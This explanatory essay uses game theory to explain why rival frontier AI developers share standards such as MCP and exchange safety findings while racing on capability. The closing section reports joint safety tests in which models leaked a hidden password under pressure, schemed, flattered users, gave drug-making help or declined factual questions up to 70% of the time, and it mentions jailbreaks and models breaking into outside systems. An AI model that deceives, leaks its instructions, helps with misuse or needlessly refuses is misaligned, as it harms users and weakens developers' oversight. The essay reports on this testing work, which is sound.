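# Why rival AI developers cooperate on standards and race on capability

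## What the developers compete for and what they do together

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Capability means how much a model can do, regardless of the risk. Perhaps ten companies are frontier developers in late 2026, nearly all in the United States or China. They compete for customers, computer chips and researchers, and each tries to build the strongest model first. They also follow common technical standards, tell one another about dangers they find in their models, and sometimes sign joint commitments. Economists study this mix of competition and cooperation with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

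### The companies and their products

The American developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok), formerly xAI, which Elon Musk heads. The best-known Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen).

Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models at the very top. By mid-July, six developers had a model that scored above 50 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to the firm's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The table shows those scores alongside median estimates of computing power from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Computing power is measured in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

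| Developer | Country | Strongest model, mid-July 2026 | Index score | Computing power, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 1.19 million |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 1.74 million |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 57 | no estimate |
| SpaceXAI | US | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 0.62 million |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 1.00 million |
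| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 51 | no estimate |
| Google DeepMind | US | outside the six | 50 or less | 1.58 million |

The computing estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The ranking of the models also changes from month to month. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second on the same index, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, the latest in a series of increasingly frequent releases.

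Most of the American developers sell access to models whose inner workings they keep private. Customers pay a subscription or a price per token, which is a word or a piece of one. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, put the price of a million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, at $50 for Claude Fable and $15 for Kimi K3. DeepSeek charged about 87 cents for the same amount from its V4 Pro. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion of that, but this overstates its lead because, when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own cut.

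Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run and alter an open-weight model, usually without paying the developer. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Moonshot probably had practical reasons, since within days of the launch demand had exceeded its computing power and it had stopped taking new subscribers. As Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, published weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, so it spreads further than it could through Moonshot alone. Gordon adds that Chinese firms accept thin margins to win market share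 and make their models a de facto standard.

China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Their income comes from consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes how text models earn little in China, so much of the growth comes from foreign customers. DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model. Semafor reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are turning towards business customers, after years in which Chinese firms gave away technology, vouchers and even cash to attract users.

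Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking skills in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A developer that pulls ahead can therefore expect a free model that approximates its own within about half a year.

### Where the chips, staff and time go

A developer can spend its money, computing power, staff and time on raising capability, lowering risk or serving customers. Safety effort is the part that goes to lowering the risk from a model instead of raising its capability. The three purposes compete for the same resources, so a chip that is answering a customer's question cannot at the same time train the next model or test the current one for dangerous behaviour. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025,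 after giving research the larger share in 2024.

Published accounts of developers' spending give little detail. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Z.ai, which had to disclose its finances before a stock-market listing, spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million on research computing and $9 million on serving customers. Neither breakdown lists safety separately. Research computing includes both experiments that make a model better at programming and experiments that make it refuse to help build a weapon, so an outsider cannot tell from the figures whether safety effort rose or fell.

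Outside reviewers' safety grades are a cruder measure, and they can't be converted into spending on chips or salaries. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the top European developer, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The spread suggests that firms in the same market make different choices about safety.

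### When competition becomes a race

Competition is a race when some of the reward goes to whoever arrives first and a latecomer cannot win it back with a better product. Most competition between firms is not a race, because a company that arrives second with a better or cheaper product can still take the customers.

By that test, the market for AI products has so far looked fairly ordinary. OpenAI was first with a mass-market chatbot, and Anthropic has since overtaken it in reported revenue. Leads in capability have been short too. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, that of OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, looked for the forces that had handed web search and social media to a few dominant firms. One is the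 network effect, where each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. The second is a loop in which more users supply data that improves the product, and the third is a price of zero, which no newcomer can undercut. They found little sign of the first two in generative AI, and the models are not free to use. Businesses also tended to buy from several suppliers at once. (Several of the paper's authors have advised technology firms on antitrust, and Farronato later joined an Anthropic advisory council.)

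Developers hurry because of the reward they expect, so past sales can't settle the matter. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings more revenue, revenue buys more computing power, and computing power makes better AI. If that loop is strong, an early lead could grow instead of fading. A developer may also expect its models to take over much of its own research, in which case arriving a few months early might be worth a great deal. No firm has yet won such a reward, so the chatbot market's record is weak evidence of its size. Investors do react sharply when a rival moves ahead. For example, Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days after the launch of Kimi K3.

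Economists can compare the AI race to a patent race, in which several firms look for the same drug. The first to secure a patent gets the sole right to sell it for years, and a firm that finishes a week later may get nothing. AI developers also spend heavily before any reward, but they get no exclusive right. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued that neither patents nor secrecy would keep new firms out for long. They expected lasting advantage to come from complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention itself, such as computing power and private data, and predicted that control of those assets would leave the market with few firms. That prediction looks about half right, because six developers had models of similar strength in July 2026, but two of them seem to take most of the revenue. The complementary assets they list also include safety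 and governance procedures. If customers insist on good safety practice, a developer that has it holds an advantage over one that does not, which could discourage it from sharing its procedures.

A patent race also has a finish, after which the losers can go home. AI developers start on the next model.

The AI contest is also often compared to a military arms race, in which two states build weapons because each fears falling behind, and what counts is the gap between them. Part of the contest does look like this. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued that American firms can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's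 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Epoch AI estimated that this lead had averaged seven months since 2023, but it made the estimate before Kimi K3 came out.

Unlike opponents in an arms race, rival AI developers trade with each other. Armies do not normally sell missiles to the other side, but SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, both rivals of its own AI division. The American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi. Gordon found that Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in one week of July. The danger also differs, because a badly tested model can harm the firm that made it and that firm's customers, whereas a missile threatens the country it is aimed at.

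### What cooperation asks of a firm

Developers cooperate in three main ways. They adopt technical standards, which are shared specifications or practices, such as a single format for connecting any model to a calendar or a database. They exchange safety findings, such as a warning that a certain kind of request gets past a model's safeguards. And they discuss pacing, which means deliberately advancing capability more slowly than they could, under common limits. Each poses a different problem because each requires a firm to give up something different. With a standard, the firm gives up its preferred design, but its product works with everyone else's. With a safety finding, it gives up knowledge it paid for and may have to admit a flaw in its own model. With a limit on pace, it gives up the lead it hoped to gain and the income that lead would have brought, perhaps before it can be sure that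 its rivals have slowed down too.

### The vocabulary of game theory

Six terms are enough to state these problems exactly.

- A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the outcome. Anthropic is a player when it decides whether to delay a release.
- A *payoff* is what a player gets from a given combination of everyone's choices, counted in whatever that player cares about. OpenAI's payoff from an early release might be the extra revenue minus the expected cost of an accident.
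- A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If all developers use one connection format, and any that switched by itself would lose customers, their common use of the format is a Nash equilibrium.
- A *dominant strategy* is a choice that serves a player best whatever the others do. If Meta would earn more by releasing a model now, both when Google releases now and when Google waits, then releasing now is dominant for Meta.
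- An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the player who caused it. If one developer's hurried model causes an accident and the public stops trusting every chatbot, the sales that its rivals lose are an externality.
- A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of a disastrous AI accident stays at 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is about 82%.

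An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. Every player may prefer another outcome that none of them can reach alone, and a game can have several equilibria, some better than others.

Rival AI developers can race and cooperate within days. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew level with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of the Intelligence Index, at about 40% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Three days later, as Berkowitz reported, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development. Either act alone would be easy to explain, but it is harder to explain why the same firms do both in the same month.

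## Why rivals agree on technical standards

Agreement on technical standards is the easiest kind of cooperation between rival developers to explain, because a firm usually earns more by following a standard than by ignoring it. It is harder to choose the standard and to deal with a leading developer that would rather have none.

### Network effects and the size of the market

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) separates direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because every new subscriber is one more person to call. Personal computers have an indirect effect. Buyers care how many other people own the same machine because software firms write more programs for popular machines. The size of the network depends on compatibility, meaning whether one firm's product works with another's. If two brands of computer run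 the same programs, their owners belong to one network.

AI assistants have an indirect network effect because more customers attract more outside programs, such as calendars and customer databases, and those programs make the assistants more useful. Each link between an assistant and a program needs a connector, software that passes requests and data back and forth. If every assistant had its own format, connecting six assistants to 10,000 programs would take up to 60,000 connectors. With one common format, each assistant and each program needs only one, or 10,006 in all. A company that writes a single connector then reaches the customers of all six assistants, so more companies write one.

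Katz and Shapiro model this with firms whose products are identical except for the size of their networks. The price a firm can charge is p = A + v(y) − z, where A is the most any customer would pay for a product that nobody else used, v(y) is the extra that customers pay for a network of y users, and z is the total quantity that all the firms sell. The model assumes that each firm chooses how much to sell, production costs nothing, and customers correctly predict the size of each network.

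In an example with two firms, suppose A is $6. Customers pay an extra $1.50 for every million users in the network, up to $12, and each million units sold lowers the price by $1.

| Situation | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No standard, customers expect equal networks | 4 million | 4 million | $4 | $16 million | $16 million |
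| Common standard | 6 million | 6 million | $6 | $36 million | $36 million |
| No standard, customers expect firm 1 to dominate | 9 million | 0 | $9 | $81 million | 0 |

Two evenly matched firms both gain from a standard, because every buyer joins the larger network and the firms can sell more and charge more. A dominant firm loses, since the standard would cut its profit from $81 million to $36 million. Its rival could not pay it enough to agree, because the two firms' joint profit would fall from $81 million to $72 million. Customers would gain $31.5 million, far more than the firms would lose together, but customers have no say in the decision. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility, while small firms tend to favour it.

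One firm can dominate in this way only if network effects are strong. In the model, a firm can hold the whole market only if v(A) is at least as large as A. If customers would pay an extra $0.50 for every million users on a network, instead of $1.50, neither firm could shut the other out, and a standard would raise each firm's profit from about $5.8 million to $9 million.

Generative AI looks closer to the weak case, because Asoni and colleagues found little sign of network effects and the leading developers are closely matched. A developer that kept its connectors proprietary would lose reach and have little chance of capturing the market.

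A standard for connectors also leaves developers free to compete on their models. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, observed that firms like to standardise the parts that complement their own technology and to keep their freedom to differ where they have a technical edge. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to have that edge in their models, which the connectors complement. The standard may even intensify the race, because a business whose data already works with both Claude and ChatGPT can switch more easily to whichever is better that month.

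### Choosing between two protocols

Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, distinguished competition to establish a standard from competition within one, and noted that firms may disagree about which they want. If two firms both want a shared standard and have no preference about which one, they can settle on one in a meeting. Agreement is harder if both want a shared standard but each favours its own, and harder still if the leading firm doesn't want one.

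Rivals who disagree over which standard to use are in a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice. Economists call the version where players prefer different choices the battle of the sexes. Suppose two AI labs must each choose protocol A or protocol B, where a protocol is a set of rules for how programs exchange messages. Lab 1 prefers A and lab 2 prefers B. The first number in each cell is lab 1's payoff.

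| | Lab 2 chooses A | Lab 2 chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab 1 chooses A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Lab 1 chooses B | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Both outcomes in which the labs choose the same standard are Nash equilibria. If both use A, lab 1 gets 4 and lab 2 gets 3. Lab 2 would prefer that both use B, but either lab would get only 1 if it switched alone. An agreed standard therefore needs no court or inspector to enforce it.

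The labs may still fail to choose the same protocol. If they choose at the same time without talking, there is a third equilibrium, in which each randomises so that the other has no reason to prefer either protocol. Let q be the chance that lab 2 picks A. Lab 1 then expects 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q from choosing A, and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from choosing B. These are equal when q is 0.4. So lab 2 picks B, its favourite, 60% of the time, and by the same reasoning lab 1 picks A, its favourite, 60% of the time. They mismatch with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and each expects a payoff of 2.2. Real companies don't choose protocols at random, but this is a reasonable picture of two firms that each hold out in the hope that the other will give way.

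A committee that tossed a coin would give each lab 3.5 on average. Even the lab that lost the toss would get 3, more than the 2.2 it would get without the committee. On these numbers, the labs would do better with the committee unless its delays wasted at least 37% of the value.

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, reached a similar conclusion when they compared committees with market leadership, in which one firm commits first and the others follow. Committees were slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and they did better overall even allowing for the value of speed. They did better still when members could also act on their own during the talks.

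Agreement gets harder as firms have more at stake in their own designs. If the payoff for winning rises from 4 to 7 and everything else stays the same, each lab sticks to its favourite standard 75% of the time, and the labs choose different standards 62.5% of the time. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) traces these vested interests to patents, money already spent on research, complementary products and head starts in development.

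Agreement also depends on how many firms must adopt a standard before it helps any of them. If three firms benefit only when all three adopt it, then everyone keeping its own design is also an equilibrium, since a firm that switches alone gives up its preferred design and gains nothing. Early makers of car parts got stuck this way, producing wheels, axles and springs in many different sizes, and the cost eventually led the industry to form the Society of Automotive Engineers.

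In 1997, modem makers were in a situation that closely resembled the two-protocol game. US Robotics had a format called X2 for faster dial-up internet, and a group around Rockwell had an incompatible one called K56Flex. According to Simcoe and Watson, just over half of internet providers had upgraded to one or the other by October, but none of the major providers had. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, announced a compromise in February 1998 and approved it that September, and modems then sold well. Although US Robotics seemed to be ahead in the market, it endorsed the compromise because its rivals had agreed to include much of its patented technology. A committee can therefore combine rival designs and divide the gains, rather than just pick one design at random.

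### The Model Context Protocol

The main example among AI developers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. If a company puts a small program called an MCP server in front of its database, any assistant that supports MCP can use the database.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's fast growth partly to its being open to all from the start. Katz and Shapiro's model suggests why openness would help. Any firm can veto a standard that must be adopted jointly, but a firm needs nobody's consent to build an adapter or adopt another firm's specifications. Once Anthropic had published MCP, OpenAI and Google could each support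 it without negotiating with Anthropic or with each other.

By December 2025, OpenAI and Google had both adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard written by a competitor. The MCP project (Model Context Protocol, 2025) listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products with full support. It also counted 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits, the ready-made code for adding MCP to a program. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same code repeatedly. The support in ChatGPT and Gemini is better evidence of cooperation, since OpenAI and Google could have promoted their own formats instead.

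Timing probably helped. Farrell and Simcoe noted that standards bodies can avoid deadlock by starting before firms have committed to rival designs. They also noted that delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, grew as the internet became more commercial. AI agents that act through other companies' software were still fairly new in 2024, so few firms had invested much in another way of connecting them.

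On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a framework for building agents. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) described the aim as a neutral home for open-source work on agents.

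Membership is cheap by the developers' standards. The Stack reported that AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid $350,000 for top-tier membership, which gives them influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of projects. Anthropic spent that much about every 19 minutes in 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its costs.

Anthropic explained the gift as a way to keep the technology "neutral, open, and community-driven". It also had a commercial reason to want neutrality, because companies that build on a rival's standard worry that the owner will wait until they depend on it and then change the terms. Farrell and Simcoe described how a leader can use a standards body to rule this out in advance, as Xerox researchers did when they gave away the Ethernet protocol for local networks. Anthropic could have kept the standard and promised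 not to change the terms, but that promise would have been easier to take back than the donation.

Unlike the committee in the two-protocol example, the foundation never had to choose between MCP and a rival format, because OpenAI and Google had already adopted MCP. Anthropic moved first and the others followed, which is market leadership in Farrell and Saloner's sense. The foundation came later, to make that result more secure. MCP is therefore good evidence that rival developers will share an interface, but much weaker evidence that a committee could settle a dispute between developers who each had a protocol to defend.

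MCP may also favour Anthropic, its author, a little. The same maintainers kept running the project after the transfer, and Anthropic had a head start in building products around it. Still, in the example's terms, OpenAI and Google seem to have decided that 3 was better than 1. Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers were not among the eight top-tier members at the launch, so they had less say over the foundation's plans, although developers can use MCP without joining. In early 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation announced 97 new members, bringing the total to more than a hundred, and named David Nalley as chair of its governing board.

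### When the leader refuses

Katz and Shapiro's model predicts that rivals will have trouble agreeing on standards when one firm is far ahead and network effects are strong, as happened with instant messaging in the late 1990s. AOL ran the largest service, and people joined it because their friends were there. When Microsoft and a smaller firm, Tribal Voice, tried to connect their services to AOL's, AOL blocked them, even though it had published its messaging protocol. Meanwhile, engineers drew up open standards, but most of the big services ignored them.

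Simcoe and Watson model this as a game of "pesky little brother", in which the follower wants to match the leader and the leader wants to be different. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the follower copies whatever the leader does and the leader then wants to move. Suppose each firm gains 1 from using its own protocol, while a match is worth 2 to the follower and costs the leader 2. In equilibrium the leader uses its own protocol 75% of the time, the follower copies that protocol 75% of the time, and their products work together 62.5% of the time. AOL's rivals had much the same experience, with spells of connection between the blocks. (If each firm gained more than 2 from its own protocol, the chase would stop and both would go their own way.)

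Government pressure helped end the standoff over instant messaging. When AOL merged with Time Warner in 2001, the US Federal Communications Commission required AOL to commit to opening its directory of who was online to rivals before it offered advanced services such as video. Several agreements to connect messaging services followed, and text messages and social networks then made the dispute less important.

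A leader can also adopt a standard and then add features that only its own products support. Microsoft did this in the 1990s with the common formats for web pages. Its additions worked only in its own browser, Internet Explorer, and many website owners began telling visitors which browser to use. Internet Explorer went from about 3% of use in 1996 to 90% by the early 2000s, though getting computer makers to preinstall it contributed a lot to that growth. An AI developer with a large enough lead could try the same thing with MCP. The foundation could keep the developer's extra features out of the official protocol but could hardly stop the developer from shipping them.

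Nvidia has most of the AI chip market and gains from keeping its technology incompatible with other hardware. Wolters Kluwer's *Frenemies in the GenAI Playground?* (2024) described this proprietary technology as a moat, because a model trained on it is very hard to adapt to other chips. The source for that claim was an anonymous submission to a European Commission consultation, and developers can avoid relying on Nvidia, as Google does by training Gemini on its own chips. The model developers, by contrast, are closely matched and share a protocol.

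Farrell and Klemperer concluded that firms in markets with network effects probably choose incompatibility too often, because it is especially profitable for dominant firms. If one AI developer pulled far ahead and began to benefit from strong network effects, it might lose interest in sharing connectors. No developer has been in that position since rivals agreed on MCP, so it is unclear whether the agreement would last.

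### Interface standards and safety standards

MCP is an interface standard, which specifies how products connect. A safety standard sets how careful a firm has to be, for instance by requiring certain tests before a release. Standards bodies write both kinds. Farrell and Simcoe estimate that about 43% of American National Standards are compatibility standards, and that much of the rest covers safety and performance measurement.

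Most standards bodies cannot enforce their standards, so they rely on persuasion and network effects. This works for an interface, because a firm that abandons it loses compatibility with other firms' products. Network effects do not hold firms to a safety standard, because a firm's tests do not become more useful to it when its rivals run them too.

Suppose a testing rule would delay releases and cost each of two labs $100 million in sales. Each lab that follows the rule also makes an accident less likely, which is worth $60 million to each lab because an accident would hurt both. If both follow the rule, each ends up $20 million better off than if neither did. But a lab that quietly drops out saves $100 million and gives up only $60 million, so it gains $40 million. In the protocol example, by contrast, a lab that dropped out on its own lost at least two-thirds of its payoff.

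Breaches of a safety standard are also harder to spot than breaches of a technical one. If an assistant departs from MCP, connections fail and customers complain, but a product may look exactly the same on release day if its developer skips half of the safety tests.

Safety standards can be of either kind. A common format for reporting dangerous flaws would be an interface standard, and rivals could adopt it for much the same reasons that they adopted MCP. A promise to fix every reported flaw within a week would cost money each time a flaw was reported. Some costly safety standards pay for themselves, because large customers refuse to buy from a firm that lacks a certificate or a government keeps its products off the market. The firm then has a reason to comply, which is to keep its sales, whether or not its rivals do.

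## Why rivals share safety findings and warnings

Sharing a safety finding is less expensive than following a safety standard. A developer that discovers a way past its model's safeguards has already done the research, and can tell a rival with little more than an email. Developers have two main reasons to share such findings for free. An accident at one firm can bring distrust and regulation on all of them, and unless firms pool their research, they spend too little on work whose results leak to rivals.

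### When a rival's accident does damage

When one developer has an accident, its competitors gain some of its customers, but they also lose trust and face any new rules that follow. A competitor has a selfish reason to help prevent the accident only if this damage outweighs the new business.

Suppose an accident at lab 1 would bring lab 2 $50 million in new business but cost lab 2 $80 million in lost trust and new rules, leaving it $30 million worse off. A warning that made the accident ten percentage points less likely would then be worth $3 million to lab 2, so lab 2 should send the warning if doing so costs less than that. If the accident would bring lab 2 $90 million in new business and the same losses, lab 2 would profit from keeping quiet.

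Nobody knows how much one developer's accident harms its rivals, but in 2026 developers acted as if the damage spreads. After unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems, OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to such threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. Government demands have also applied to firms as a group. In December 2026 the White House published safety deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each firm is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls a month later. These commitments are voluntary and had several causes, so they are only weak evidence that one firm's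 accident leads to rules for the rest.

### Research that leaks to a rival

A spillover is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches its rivals without payment. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents the classic model of how spillovers affect joint research. In the model, two firms first choose how much research to do, either separately or together, and then compete in the product market.

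The price is a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold and b is the slope of demand. Each firm starts with a cost of A per unit. If a firm does x units of research, its own unit cost falls by x and its rival's falls by βx, where β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. The research costs γx²/2, so each extra unit of it costs more than the one before. Once both firms have chosen their research, firm 1 sells

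q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b.

The last term in the brackets is the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1. That research lowers firm 1's costs through the spillover, which helps firm 1, but it also makes firm 2 a cheaper competitor. The help outweighs the harm when β is above one half. A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores what its research does to its rival, whereas two firms that set their budgets together, to maximise their combined profit, take it into account. They therefore do more research than separate firms when β is above one half, and less when it is below. The amounts per firm are

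separate research: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

joint research: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

For example, suppose the demand slope b is 1, the research cost parameter γ is 2 and the initial margin a − A is 10. At a spillover of 0.2, firms that choose their research separately each do 18 / 6.84 = 2.63 units, and firms that choose it jointly each do 12 / 7.56 = 1.59.

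| Spillover | How firms set research | Research per firm | Sales per firm | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Separately | 2.63 | 4.39 | 12.3 |
| 0.2 | Jointly | 1.59 | 3.97 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | Separately | 1.75 | 4.39 | 16.2 |
| 0.8 | Jointly | 3.13 | 5.21 | 17.4 |

At the high spillover, cooperation raises research by almost 80%, and customers benefit because the firms sell more at a lower price. At the low spillover, it cuts research by about 40%. The firms earn more by cooperating in both cases, so an outsider can't tell from their willingness to sign a research pact whether the pact will increase research.

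In this model, firms that do joint research set their budgets together. Swapping results only raises the spillover, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction to the paper, treated a spillover of 1 as perfect communication between the partners. With the numbers above, two firms that shared all their results but set their budgets separately would each do only 1.43 units of research, less than at a spillover of 0.8, because each could rely on the other's work. If they also set their budgets together, each would do 4 units. AI developers mostly exchange findings and keep their budgets separate, so the model gives some reason to worry that sharing alone could weaken the incentive to do the research.

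Real firms also do joint and separate research at the same time. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* presents a later model that allows for this. In the model, two firms do between 20% and 80% of their research jointly, and the share rises with the spillover.

### What carries over to safety research

Safety research has the same free-riding problem. A developer that pays for a better way to detect deception in AI models gets only part of the benefit if its rivals can read about the method and use it. Much of this work probably has high spillovers, since d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected generic research to spill over more than specific, applied development. For example, a test for dangerous biological knowledge can work on any company's model, while a fix to one model's filter may be useless for others.

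The threshold of one half applies less well to safety research. It exists because research in the model cuts production costs, which makes the rival a stronger competitor. Safety research that only prevents accidents doesn't have this effect. If accidents hurt the whole industry, a competitor gains from the research even when none of it leaks, so pooling could increase research at any level of spillover. But where customers pay for safety, a safer rival takes sales, and the original reasoning partly applies.

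The model also leaves out any reward for arriving first. A developer might use better safety methods to move faster instead of lowering its risk. The model's two firms are identical and choose their research only once. The original paper calls its analysis "very partial", and the model is more useful here for understanding incentives than for predicting how much safety research AI developers will do.

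### The Frontier Model Forum

Rival developers exchange safety findings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that started in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June. The Forum's early work was fairly modest, such as alerting researchers at other firms when Anthropic published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

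All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share more information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test a model or strengthen its safeguards.

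By February 2026, rival developers had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This is weak evidence of how much the exchange achieved, because the Forum gave no examples or figures and its members fund it.

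There is no sign that any member has lost its competitive position through the exchange. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a firm that reports one gives up little and can expect similar reports in return. Capabilities of concern are more sensitive, because a developer that warned its rivals that an unreleased model could break into well-defended networks would also reveal how far ahead it was. The Forum acknowledged that sharing loses its value quickly if firms fear competitive disadvantage, and the agreement lets each member withhold such information.

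Outsiders can't check how the members handle this, because the full agreement is not public. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* makes this point but also describes an advantage of private channels. A company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share sensitive safety work with other labs even if they wouldn't let the researchers publish it.

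SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Until it does, a warning about a flaw might not reach some of the firms whose accidents would hurt everyone.

### The joint tests of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results on 27 August. Both switched off some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

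OpenAI (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were the best of the models tested at following a developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. In one test, the researchers hid a password in the instructions and tried to coax it out. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly on the easier version. In one failure on a harder version, Opus 4 identified the trick in its written reasoning but still revealed the password in its answer. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions designed to catch invented answers, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more answers. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a goal.

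Anthropic looked for problems such as self-preservation, help with misuse and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, meaning inclined to act against their developers' intentions.

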